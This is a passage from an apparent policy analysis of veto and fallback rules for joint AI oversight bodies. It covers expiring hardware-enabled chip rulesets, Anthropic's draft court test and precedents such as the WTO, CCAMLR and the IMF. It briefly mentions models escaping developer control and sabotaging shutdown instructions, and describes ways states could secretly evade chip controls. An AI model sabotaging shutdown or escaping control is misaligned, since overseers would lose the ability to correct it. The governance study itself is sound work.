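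A charter can instead lower the threshold after a delay, as Intelsat's early rules did for some decisions. The nine members might at first need seven votes to stop a release, then only five if they are still deadlocked after 14 days. In the earlier example with three developers who always vote no, the chance of stopping the release would rise from zero to 89% on the fifteenth day.

A chair or secretariat could also hold the power to act alone. A secretariat's staff work on the subject every day and do not sell AI models. The draft superintelligence treaty, for example, lets the head of its technical body change a training limit for 30 days. Members that care about this power would probably fight over who gets the job.

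A court or arbitrator is less involved in the members' disputes, but someone has to bring it a case, and it then has to learn the facts. The bill that Anthropic circulated in October relies on a court.

A measure can also lapse or return on a fixed date without any member acting, as happens under a snapback and, in part, under the seabed authority's two-year rule. No member has to take the blame for the result, but any member that prefers it can wait for the date to arrive.

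None of these designs always favours caution. If a model needs approval before release, a chair could use a fallback power to approve it, or a charter could treat it as approved if the members had not decided within 60 days. A developer could then also argue that speed matters, since a few months' delay can make a new model obsolete.

### Expiring rules built into AI chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sets out an unusually detailed design for a fallback in AI oversight. Each advanced AI chip would carry a tamper-resistant processor that enforces a ruleset, such as a limit on the size of training runs. A small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, would write the rules, and a chip would accept a new ruleset only if every approver had signed it with a cryptographic key. Smaller states could share one key. The paper discusses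 majority voting as an alternative but predicts that major states would resist it, because a majority could slow the type of chip that one of them relies on.

Every ruleset has an expiry date, perhaps three months away, which the chip checks against its own clock. The chip locks if it has no valid ruleset. Without an expiry date, a state could delay installing a strict new ruleset until its rivals had installed it, and then be the only one able to break the new rules. Early versions might last only a month so that engineers could fix bugs quickly.

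If every approver had to sign before an expiring ruleset could be replaced or extended, a single approver could shut down everyone's chips by refusing. An approver that had found a way around the controls on its own chips would gain the most from a shutdown. The paper therefore proposes letting some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the old ruleset.

Suppose three approvers, A, B and C, must all sign each new ruleset, and the current one runs from January to the end of March. In February, researchers find that a training method produces models that escape their developers' control. A and B want to ban the method, but C refuses, so the new ruleset fails.

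If A and B now sign an extension, the chips keep working for another three months, the dangerous method remains legal, and C gets what it wanted. If they refuse, every chip locks on 1 April, including those in A and B, because C's signature alone is not enough for an extension.

A and B can therefore threaten C with losing the use of its chips unless it accepts the ban. They could make the same threat to get C's technology or a trade concession. The paper notes that some people might welcome this leverage if it produced safer rules or a fairer division of AI's benefits. C will take the threat more seriously if A and B have fewer chips to lose, or large stocks of older chips without the controls.

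If only A wants the ban, B and C can extend the old rules every three months indefinitely, and A cannot stop them. Letting a majority extend the rules prevents a shutdown, but it favours members who prefer the existing rules, which may be too loose.

Having nine approvers instead of three makes it harder to adopt new rules and easier to extend old ones. If each approver is 90% likely to sign any given document, all nine sign a new ruleset 39% of the time, while all three would sign it 73% of the time. An extension needs only five of the nine signatures and gets them more than 99% of the time. If eight approvers want the ban and C refuses, five of the eight have to withhold their signatures to lock the chips, compared with two when there are three approvers. A larger group is therefore better protected against blackmail but more likely to keep using outdated rules.

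The paper also describes how an approver could abuse an extension. Suppose A, B and C all sign the ban, but one signature is enough to extend a ruleset. C secretly signs an extension of the old rules and loads it onto the chips in some of its data centres. Those chips cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists, so C can keep using the banned method while A and B obey the ban.

Requiring more signatures for an extension makes a secret extension harder to arrange, but it also makes it easier for members to extract concessions by refusing to sign.

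| Approvers | Signatures needed to extend | Fewest that can block an extension | Fewest that can extend in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | None, since all must sign |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | None, since all must sign |

With three approvers, every possible threshold looks unsatisfactory. With nine, a threshold of three or five makes both abuses fairly hard. But nine governments often belong to two or three alliances, and the members of each might act together.

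The paper also suggests two technical remedies. Chips could prove remotely which ruleset they are running, and their hardware could prevent a return to an earlier one. But C could claim that some chips were lost in transit and move them to a hidden data centre. Alternatively, each approver's key could be kept in a controlled device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting rulesets. The paper leaves the details of that device to further research.

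### A restrictive baseline and a one-way ratchet

When a ruleset expires, the chips could switch to a permanent, more restrictive baseline instead of locking. The baseline might allow hospitals and offices to keep using existing models but forbid research on frontier models. In the story of A, B and C, on 1 April ordinary services would continue and frontier research would stop.

A and B would have a weaker threat because C would lose less. The paper suggests that a generous enough baseline could make extensions unnecessary. But any approver could then stop frontier research everywhere by refusing to sign the next ruleset, and a government happy with the baseline would have no reason to negotiate. The paper predicts that major states would reject any arrangement that could exclude them from frontier research indefinitely. It also says a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions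 of the chips.

A ratchet is a rule that later rulesets can become more permissive but never stricter. The approvers could create one by making updates optional, since users would install only the updates that gave them new options. Nobody would then need to fear that a future ruleset would target them.

But A, B and C could not impose the ban in February, or force anyone to fix a security flaw, even if all three wanted to. A ratchet therefore makes sense only if the first ruleset is very strict. In the paper's scenario, a serious accident convinces governments that there is a danger, but they don't know how large it is. They ban every computation above a moderate size on the new chips, then add exceptions as they learn which uses are safe. Even then, the approvers could not lower the limit later as training methods improved.

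C can also respond to blackmail by cheating. The paper's second appendix models an agreement between two powers. Keeping an equal agreement is worth 1 to each, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing the race and a catastrophe are both worth nothing. A race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If cheating first gives a power an even chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.68. So C would accept demands that took up to about a third of the agreement's value, but would do better to cheat if they took more.

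If C could disable the controls while its rivals' chips still obeyed them, its chance of winning might be 70%. Cheating would then be worth about 0.95, and even a small demand could make C break the agreement. The model is crude, and its results depend heavily on how much a government values winning. Still, approvers tempted to threaten a shutdown should probably keep their demands modest.

### The court test in Anthropic's draft bill

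On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of the US Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text, last edited on 29 September, with an empty findings section and several blanks for penalties and deadlines. The draft doesn't name Anthropic, but the company confirmed to Reuters that the draft reflects its policy proposals.

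Under the draft, outside evaluators would assess each leading developer's models every 180 days. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department. To stop the model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, who could suspend it for an initial 45 days. No other federal agency or official could order a suspension.

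The judge could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode finds further hurdles in the text. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces his comments, in which he says that Commerce would have to show in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would owe its view no deference. The judge would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, but would not be instructed to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

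The model would remain available while the judge considered the case. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that in September a group of US senators discussed the reverse order, in which the government would block a model first and the company could then challenge the decision in court. Delay would favour the developer under the first plan and the government under the second, even if the same judge heard the same evidence.

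Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the company's draft bill in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wants a court to act quickly in an emergency, as it can over urgent workplace or chemical hazards, and to guard against abuse of a substantial power. He accepts that the bar for using the power must not be so high that nobody ever does. He points out that a judge could halt a developer's internal use of a model, which would close a gap in Amodei's June proposal.

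The comparison with workplace hazards helps Anthropic less than it seems to because, as thezvi notes, a court can issue a temporary order against such a hazard without first notifying the employer. He thinks officials should take a dangerous model down before arguing over it, since some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI is more sympathetic. He considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, that bill would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. But Bullock thinks even someone who takes safety seriously might limit emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly. The events of June gave Anthropic an obvious reason for such distrust.

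The test would probably have prevented the June shutdown, which would have been better if the danger was as small as Anthropic says. But a judge would also have to refuse a request to stop a model that was likely to cause a disaster in a year's time.

Officials also might not have to use the court at all. Cimino says the power would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers, while the draft forbids any other agency from suspending a model. These are consistent only if an export control doesn't count as a suspension, but in June one had that effect. Officials who expected to lose in court might then use export controls again.

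Anthropic's standard has varied. Its June framework defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material" and does not require it to be imminent. In a letter of 15 October to California's governor, the company said the government should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a "serious risk". An official could show that a risk is material or serious much earlier than they could show that it is imminent.

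Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the clauses of its draft bill that override state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino offered only to discuss the court test and the damage thresholds further. On 5 November, the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the text as an early, private draft, and Anthropic had apparently not published a new version by early December.

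### Why a member with the power to act might still bargain

A member that can get its way by acting alone may see little point in listening to the others. Officials did spend hours asking Anthropic to cooperate before they used export controls in the June order, but they were negotiating with the power to switch off the company's main product. De Mooy thinks developers have gone along with the government's reviews since then because they expect resisting to be worse for them than complying. The threat of export controls has produced agreements, but largely on the government's terms.

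A fallback changes what members will agree to. Suppose a government wants to delay a model by 12 months and its developer wants no delay. Failing to agree would harm both, for instance through legal fees and damaged relations, and each considers that harm as bad as moving the delay two months further from what it wants. The government will then accept a delay up to two months shorter than the one it expects if talks fail, and the developer will accept one up to two months longer.

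| What happens if talks fail | Expected delay | Delays both would accept |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases the model | None | 0 to 2 months |
| The government imposes 12 months | 12 months | 10 to 12 months |
| A court imposes 12 months half of the time | 6 months | 4 to 8 months |
| The government imposes 3 months, after which the order lapses | 3 months | 1 to 5 months |

A power to act alone doesn't end bargaining in this example, because using it has downsides for the government. If it had none, the government would insist on the full 12 months. The June order did have downsides for the United States, and thezvi argues that it permanently damaged relations with allies and the reputation of American technology. Without any fallback, the developer is in the same strong position, since it can wait for the release it wants. The objection that a fallback favors one side therefore also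 applies to a default that favors one side.

A founder who wants both sides to bargain can weaken the fallback, for example by requiring a delay before anyone uses it. The delay gives members time to find a compromise, but it can also discourage one. If the threshold falls from seven votes to five after 14 days, five members who want a stop order can wait instead of persuading two more. The wait may also be too long in an emergency.

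A high trigger keeps a member from using the power in ordinary disputes, but if it is too high, the power has little effect on the bargaining. Suppose the government in the example had a 10% chance of winning under Anthropic's court test, and the judge suspended the model for only the initial 45 days. The expected delay would be 4.5 days, so the developer would concede little more than it would without the fallback. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

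Basing the trigger on events officials can observe may help. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials could act once a model had sabotaged a shutdown instruction, without having to predict how many people it would kill. They could also begin with something milder than a shutdown, such as disabling one capability. Anthropic opposes a legal requirement to build kill switches for whole models but supports steps such as disabling a single AI agent or cutting off one customer. A member with several milder options would have less excuse for taking the most drastic step.

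If an order issued by one member has an expiry date, that member needs support from the others to keep it in force. For example, if a government's order lapses after 30 days unless six of the nine members renew it, the government has a month to convince them. The charter would also have to stop the government from reissuing the order on day 31, perhaps by requiring new evidence, or the expiry date would have little effect.

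Later review can discourage abuse, especially if a member that acted without good reason has to pay compensation. It works better for decisions to halt a model than for decisions to release its weights. A reviewer who finds that a halt was a mistake can let the model back on the market, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require the developer to preserve the weights in the meantime, though the developer would still have lost sales and perhaps its lead over a competitor. But if one member has used a fallback power to release a model's weights to the public, no reviewer can get them back. Letting one member halt a model is therefore much easier to defend than letting one member release it.

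## Do vetoes paralyse a body or bring in the members it needs?

Defenders say vetoes bring in members that would otherwise stay away, and that members comply with rules they could have blocked. Critics say a body with many vetoes does very little. The UN Security Council supports both views, since none of its five permanent members has ever left and any of them can stop it from acting. The records of such bodies can't settle what would happen in an AI body, but they show which decisions members block, how long the blockage lasts and what the other members do in the meantime.

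### How common vetoes are, and how officials rate them

*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) compiles the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. About 44% used majority voting, 35% required unanimity and 18% used weighted voting, while a few had no rule. Most of these organisations therefore did not originally give every member a veto.

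Founders have given members vetoes more often in small bodies. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, an organisation with five founding members has roughly an even chance of requiring unanimity. The chance falls to about 25% with 15 founders and close to zero with more than 40. A security remit raises it by 48 percentage points. If a handful of governments founded an AI body because they saw frontier models as a security matter, it would resemble the bodies whose founders have usually insisted on a veto.

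Sometimes the veto was plainly a condition of membership. Australia was the only developed country among the founders of the International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that mine aluminium ore. It wanted decisions to be unanimous, and the others agreed so that it would join. But founders can also attract a member they need by giving it more votes. An organisation is 76 percentage points more likely to use weighted voting if it is a bank or fund, because such a body needs members with money.

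For these figures, Blake and Payton recorded only the rule that each organisation's top body used for ordinary decisions when the organisation was founded. They could not find the rules of another 68 organisations. Their data also leave out negotiations that collapsed over voting rules, because those produced no organisation.

The fact that founders chose a rule doesn't show how well it works. Among 30 international organisations between 1980 and 2011, the output of decisions grew faster in the long run in those that relied more on majority voting. That supports the critics of vetoes, although a body can pass many resolutions without solving any problems.

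Officials seem to share the critics' view. In a survey summarised by Forethought, people working at international organisations thought that organisations solved problems less well under consensus rules. The summary doesn't give the size of this effect. Founders may also choose consensus for the hardest problems, in which case the organisations would look ineffective under any rule.

Defenders of vetoes have some survey evidence on compliance. For *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?* (2024), Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk described an imaginary organisation to officials at 35 real ones and asked how far its members would follow its rules. On a scale from −2 to 2, the 978 answers averaged about 0.15 higher when every member could take part in decisions than when a few powerful states dominated them. The average was also about 0.17 higher when the organisation used economic sanctions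 rather than public criticism.

This supports vetoes less than it first appears to, because the experiment didn't mention them and members can also take part in decisions under majority voting. A veto for only five members is probably closer to the version in which powerful states dominate. Only 8.4% of the officials invited to the wider survey took part.

The right to leave can partly substitute for a veto. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that 41% of organisations requiring unanimity have an exit clause, compared with 57% of those that decide by majority, with one vote per state.

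### The Baruch Plan and the veto over punishment

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative, presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, taking control in stages. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch told the commission.

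The punishment clause was Baruch's own addition. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), the officials and scientists who had drafted the earlier American proposal unanimously opposed the clause. They thought of international control as a warning system. They estimated that a country that seized an atomic plant would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat, and that other countries could go to war in that time. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months, which would leave little time for debate.

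The United States was asking others to give up a protection it had insisted on for itself. A year earlier, American negotiators had supported the Security Council veto because their government would not let an international body order American troops into action without its consent. The Soviet Union used the same argument in 1946, when its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, said that undermining the unanimity of the permanent members would be wrong and perhaps fatal. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates applauded Baruch's speech and then complained in private that the veto clause was "unrealistic".

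The commission argued until May 1948, when it reported a stalemate. Members suspended the talks in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

The Baruch Plan might well have failed even without its veto clause. The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about inspection, international ownership and how long the United States would remain the only country with the bomb. Soviet documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

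But the clause did make refusal easier, because the Soviet Union could defend the UN Charter instead of explaining what was wrong with inspections. It may also have led the Americans to miss an opening. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed letting the control commission make inspection decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". According to Wu, the Americans never explored which cases it meant.

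When states eventually set up the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, they kept the Security Council veto. The agency's board can find by vote that a country has broken its commitments, but a permanent member of the Council can still veto new sanctions in response.

### Security Council vetoes that ended investigations

A permanent member can also use its veto to end something the Council has already started. In August 2015 the Council unanimously set up a team with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and Islamic State for an attack with mustard gas. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over the government's attacks.

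That autumn the team's mandate came up for renewal. Russia vetoed three extensions in less than four weeks, the last for only 30 days. It complained that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun, where a sarin attack had killed dozens of people in April. In late October the team blamed the Syrian government for that attack, and it closed on 17 November.

The governments that wanted an investigation took the matter to the OPCW, whose members can decide by a two-thirds majority if they can't reach consensus. In June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify attackers. The OPCW's new team published its first findings in April 2020, almost two and a half years after the old one closed, and again blamed the Syrian air force. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. The team remained in place after the Assad government fell in December 2024.

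The North Korean case was similar, but the replacement was weaker. From 2009 a panel of experts reported to the Council on how well countries were enforcing sanctions on North Korea. The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. In March 2024, while the panel was investigating reports of North Korean arms shipments to Russia, 13 of the Council's 15 members voted to renew it. China abstained and Russia vetoed, so the panel closed at the end of April.

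In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, announced their own monitoring team. It published two reports in 2025, the first on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team has good intelligence, but it has no UN mandate, and countries friendly to North Korea can dismiss it as a group of North Korea's opponents.

Russia ended the monitoring but could not end the sanctions, because they have no expiry date and any other permanent member could veto a resolution to lift them. Russia had asked the Council to put the sanctions up for regular review, which would have given Russia the same power over them as it had over the panel.

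Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member of the Security Council casts a veto. Russia explained its reasons after vetoing the renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, but the panel was not reinstated.

### The World Trade Organization's missing judges

Under the reverse consensus rule at the World Trade Organization (WTO), described earlier, a losing country cannot block a ruling by itself. But members fill posts on the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, by ordinary consensus, so any one of them can block an appointment.

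The United States opposed the reappointment of one Appellate Body member in 2016 and blocked every appointment from 2017. It accused the body of missing deadlines, treating its earlier rulings as binding precedent and inventing obligations that countries had never accepted. Other countries shared some of these complaints. Three of the body's seven members must hear each appeal, and in December 2019 only one remained. That member's term ended in November 2020, and the body has been empty since.

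A country that loses a World Trade Organization case can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members, and the ruling has no legal effect while the appeal is pending. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing to the European Union over its ban on nickel ore exports. The United States did it a month later, after losing several cases about its steel and aluminium tariffs. Losing countries can therefore block rulings, even though no one has amended the rule that used to prevent it.

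About 130 members have repeatedly proposed to start filling the vacant judges' posts at the WTO, and the United States has blocked the proposal more than 80 times. Some trade lawyers suggested that the other members could appoint judges by majority vote, since the WTO's charter allows voting when consensus fails. The members never tried this, presumably because they feared that the United States would ignore the new judges or leave. If so, the American veto rested on the country's importance to the WTO as well as on the WTO's rules.

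In 2020 the European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and others worked around the empty appeals body by agreeing to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025, and the arrangement now covers more than 50 members, counting each EU country separately. The arbitrators had decided only two appeals by the end of 2025, though members may settle more readily when they know an appeal would be heard. The arrangement doesn't cover disputes with the United States or India, which haven't joined. The European Union also changed its law so that it could retaliate against a country that appealed to the empty body.

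### Antarctic protected areas and krill

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) manages fishing in the Southern Ocean. Its 27 members (26 countries and the European Union) decide by consensus. In 2009 it promised to create a network of marine protected areas, and it now has two such areas.

Taipei Times (2014) reported that China and Russia had blocked proposed protected areas in East Antarctica and the Ross Sea, which supporters had been trying to create for four years. The commission approved the Ross Sea area in 2016, after its sponsors accepted a 35-year expiry date and a zone for krill research fishing. Concessions and persistence can therefore overcome a veto, but the commission has not created a protected area since.

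At the latest meeting, in October 2026, China and Russia again blocked a reserve of 456,000 square kilometres near the Antarctic Peninsula, which Argentina and Chile had proposed. According to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules*, China proposed its own area and wanted to redefine protected areas as smaller, temporary and open to some fishing. The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas* reports that several members agreed to keep negotiating over the peninsula before the next meeting. Russian fisheries scientists quoted in Fishnews' *Россия отстаивала свои интересы на сессии АНТКОМ* say that linking this reserve to new krill rules has no scientific or legal basis and would push vessels out of the best grounds in the best months.

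The commission's krill rules come close to a natural experiment. Krill are small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat. In the Atlantic sector, CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-01* (2024) caps the catch at 620,000 tonnes until members agree how to divide a larger limit among smaller areas. Another measure, 51-07, spread that catch across the sector and allowed no more than a quarter of it to come from the waters around the Antarctic Peninsula, where predators feed. The cap has no expiry date, but members had to renew measure 51-07 periodically.

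In 2021, CCAMLR's members renewed the measure dividing the krill catch between areas, even though talks on protected areas failed that year, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Efforts to Expand Southern Ocean Protections Stall at CCAMLR* (2021). China and Russia blocked its renewal in 2024 and the measure lapsed, according to Mongabay's *More krill fishing and no new protected areas for Antarctic seas* (2024). Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy's *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty* (2024) notes that the whole 620,000 tonnes can now come from one place.

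China had been pushing to lift the overall cap, but the cap survived because the countries that wanted more fishing needed everyone's consent. In 2025 Chile, Argentina, the European Union, New Zealand, South Korea and others resisted an expansion, according to a WWF account in Marine Technology News' *CCAMLR Talks End Without Consensus on Krill Fishing* (2025). In 2026 Norway proposed a higher limit and also failed. The other measure involved the same members, fishery and consensus rule, but it had an expiry date, so its opponents could end it by withholding consent.

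The fleet reached the cap for the first time in 2025, and the fishery closed on 1 August. In 2026 it closed on 12 August, according to The Fish Site's *Antarctic krill fishery closes for 2026* (2026). WWF says the lapse caused the first early closure, which may be partly right. But CCAMLR shows that catches have risen since 2010, largely because of Norway, and vessels might have reached the cap even under the old division. The lapse has a clearer effect on where they can fish.

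Deadlock can also close a fishery. The toothfish fishery around South Georgia is closed because members have not agreed on a catch limit, according to Newsinfo's *Криль оказался между сетями и запретами*. In October a British proposal to set a limit for the coming season failed. Britain needed consensus to open that fishery, while Russia and China could loosen the krill rules just by objecting.

### The International Monetary Fund's 85% threshold

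The United States has held a veto at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) since the 1940s, and the IMF still makes large decisions quickly. The veto comes from an 85% voting threshold for changes to the IMF's charter and to its quotas, which determine each member's contribution and most of its votes. The United States cannot block an ordinary loan by itself, because approval needs only a simple majority of the votes cast on the executive board.

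In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that doubled members' quotas and moved more than 6% of them to fast-growing economies such as China. The US government had helped negotiate the reform, but Congress would not approve it until December 2015. It took effect the following month, more than five years after the governors' vote. Meanwhile the IMF lent tens of billions of euros to Greece, Ireland and Portugal, partly with money borrowed from its members.

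A second delay came early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when many governments wanted the IMF to issue special drawing rights, a reserve asset that members can exchange for hard currency. Issuing them also needs 85% of the vote, and the Trump administration opposed it. The IMF issued $650 billion worth in August 2021, after President Biden had taken office. In the meantime, it made emergency loans to dozens of countries, but these have to be repaid, unlike special drawing rights.

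The threshold has not changed. In December 2023 the governors approved another quota increase, this time of 50%. It missed its first deadline, in November 2024, because Congress had not consented.

While it waited for a larger share of the votes at the IMF, China led the founding of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016 and which the United States has not joined. Major decisions there need 75% of the votes, and China has slightly more than 25%, so it can veto them, as the United States can at the IMF. Forethought notes that Britain joined with about 3% of the votes and the Netherlands with about 1%, which suggests that some rich countries will join a body in which another member has a veto and they don't.

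It is hard to say how much of the IMF's success comes from confining the veto to a few decisions. Lending money is also easier to decide on than punishing a great power. Forethought cites an older study that attributes the efficiency of weighted-voting bodies to clear functions, objective criteria and competent staff. An AI body could have competent staff, but it would lack objective criteria while the science of testing is unsettled.

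### Vetoes over creating, renewing and applying a rule

In these cases the effect of an objection depended largely on what the objector could block.

| Veto over | What one objection leaves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a rule | No rule | Antarctic protected areas since 2016 |
| Renewing a rule | No rule, though members had relied on it | The division of the krill catch |
| Filling a post | A rule with nobody to apply it | The WTO's Appellate Body |
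| Applying a rule | A rule, and a breach without punishment | Sanctions over chemical weapons in Syria |
| Loosening or repealing a rule | The existing rule | The krill cap, the North Korea sanctions |

The argument that vetoes bring in members is strongest when the veto applies to new rules, because a government that can refuse a new obligation takes little risk by joining. But the body may then create very few rules. In the Antarctic, for example, supporters of protected areas have waited ten years for another one to be created.

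A veto over applying a rule is harder to defend on these grounds, because the member has already accepted the obligation. There is a defence in Maggi and Morelli's model, described earlier. Where nobody can enforce a vote, a member may ignore a decision it strongly opposes, so outvoting it achieves little. This argument fits the Security Council, which could hardly have forced Russia to carry out sanctions on Syria, but it does not justify also letting Russia close the team that identified the attackers.

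The power to block renewal is the easiest of these powers to overlook and may be the most damaging. Each renewal gives members a new chance to object, even though an expiry date often looks like a modest concession that helps a measure pass. Suppose the nine-member body must unanimously renew a testing rule each year, and each member independently has a 98% chance of agreeing. The rule has an 83% chance (0.98⁹) of surviving any one renewal, but only a 40% chance of surviving five. If six votes were enough, it would almost certainly survive all five.

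Real members' opinions are not independent from year to year, so the 40% is probably too low for a body whose members are on good terms. But it also leaves out the danger that a member's interests will change. Russia, for example, voted to renew the panel every year until it began to need North Korean ammunition.

A rule without an expiry date has the opposite problem, because under unanimity one member's veto can keep it in force after it has stopped working. This could happen with the training limits in the draft superintelligence treaty.

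### What changes when companies are members

None of these bodies gives companies a vote, which limits the comparison with a joint oversight body. A government can require a developer by law to submit to oversight, so a veto is less necessary to secure a developer's membership than to secure that of the United States or China. If the body is voluntary, however, a developer can refuse to join as freely as a country can.

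The cases also suggest a danger particular to companies. Russia ended an investigation that embarrassed its ally, and later one that embarrassed Russia itself. If an AI body had to renew its evaluators' mandate by consensus, a developer could wait until the evaluators found something damaging and then object. It could criticise their methods, as Russia did over Syria, without having to dispute the findings, and sometimes the criticism would be correct.

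A veto over appointments would be less obvious. A developer that disliked a strict chief evaluator could block the successor by claiming that no candidate was suitable. The WTO might have avoided its vacancies with a clause that kept each judge in office until members agreed on a replacement. But under such a clause, members who like the current evaluator could block every successor.

A developer's veto would also be harder for other members to work around than Russia's has been for governments. Governments replaced the North Korea panel partly because they could watch ships and bank transfers without North Korea's help. Trade arbitrators can read the same documents as the judges they replace. But nobody outside the company can fully test an unreleased model kept on the developer's servers. When Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had no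 other way to examine the model and had to wait for Washington to relent. Anyone with enough computing power can test a model with downloadable weights, but only after its release.

Companies can sometimes do better than a deadlocked body. The Association of Responsible Krill Harvesting Companies has kept its members out of certain penguin feeding grounds since 2019, and after the failed 2025 meeting it said they would keep avoiding more than 74,000 square kilometres, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025). The commitment apparently remains in place despite the loss of measure 51-07. But the companies chose the zones themselves and can drop them at any time, and the area is about a sixth the size of the reserve that Argentina and Chile want. Developers that kept testing their models while an AI body was deadlocked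 would likewise choose which tests to run.

The effect of letting outside organisations participate also seems to depend on the voting rule. In the 30 international organisations mentioned earlier, more access for companies, campaigners and experts was associated with faster growth in decisions where members relied heavily on majority voting, and with slower growth where each state had a veto. A plausible reason is that outsiders' information helps a majority to act, whereas one government with a veto can stop a decision however good the information is. These outsiders mostly observed and spoke, so the figures are weak evidence about the effect of giving companies votes.

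Consensus would also suit a company because it is opaque. A proposal can disappear from the agenda without a recorded vote, and the public may never learn which developer objected. Gould notes that democratic governments appreciate this opacity because it lets them bargain in secret. A company that needs its customers' trust would appreciate it even more. Founders who want to give developers a veto could at least require them to use it in public and explain why, as the General Assembly now asks of the Security Council's permanent members.

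Vetoes can also cover membership. According to Forethought, the fusion project ITER requires unanimity to admit new members. The same rule could cause problems among AI developers, who compete with applicants for customers in a way that governments rarely do. If three developers each had a veto over admissions, any of them could keep a fourth out of the body. Exclusion might do little harm if the system were voluntary. But if models needed the body's approval before release, the fourth company would have to submit its product to a body in which only its competitors could vote.

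## Is advice heeded, and do voting companies capture the body?

The choice between giving developers a vote and only consulting them depends on whether advice changes decisions, and on whether voting companies mostly inform or steer the other members.

Five existing bodies provide some evidence. None of them oversees AI, and industry has seats and votes in only two of them.

| Body | Who decides | Who advises | Industry's votes |
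|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN, for internet names | A board with 16 voting directors | Governments | None directly, though industry groups help choose some directors |
| World Health Organization emergency committees | The director-general | A committee of experts | None |
| Meta's Oversight Board | The board on single posts, Meta on policy | The board, on policy | Meta alone decides policy |
| International Labour Organization | Governments, employers and workers | Independent experts | About a quarter |
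| FINRA, for US brokers | A board supervised by a federal agency | Committees of member firms | A minority |

### Governments' advice and the .amazon domain

ICANN, a California nonprofit, coordinates the internet's system of names, including endings such as .com. Governments advise it through its Governmental Advisory Committee, which sends a nonvoting liaison to the board. This is the reverse of the plans in which companies would advise a public agency that oversees AI. It is closer to how SAFA, the standards body that three AI developers are planning, might work if it asked governments for their views.

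In April 2012 Amazon applied to run .amazon and its Chinese and Japanese equivalents. Brazil and Peru objected that a private company would take a name that people in the Amazon region might want to use for public purposes. ICANN had a list of place names that needed government consent, but "Amazon" was not on it. The application scored 41 out of 41 in ICANN's initial review.

Under the rules at the time, an application faced a "strong presumption" against it if the governments advised by consensus that it should not proceed. Any government could prevent such advice by formally objecting, as the United States did at first. According to Domain Incite, a trade publication, the United States changed its position partly to placate foreign leaders, including Brazil's president, who were angry about Edward Snowden's revelations of American spying. In July 2013 the committee's chair asked whether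 anyone objected to advising against .amazon, and nobody did.

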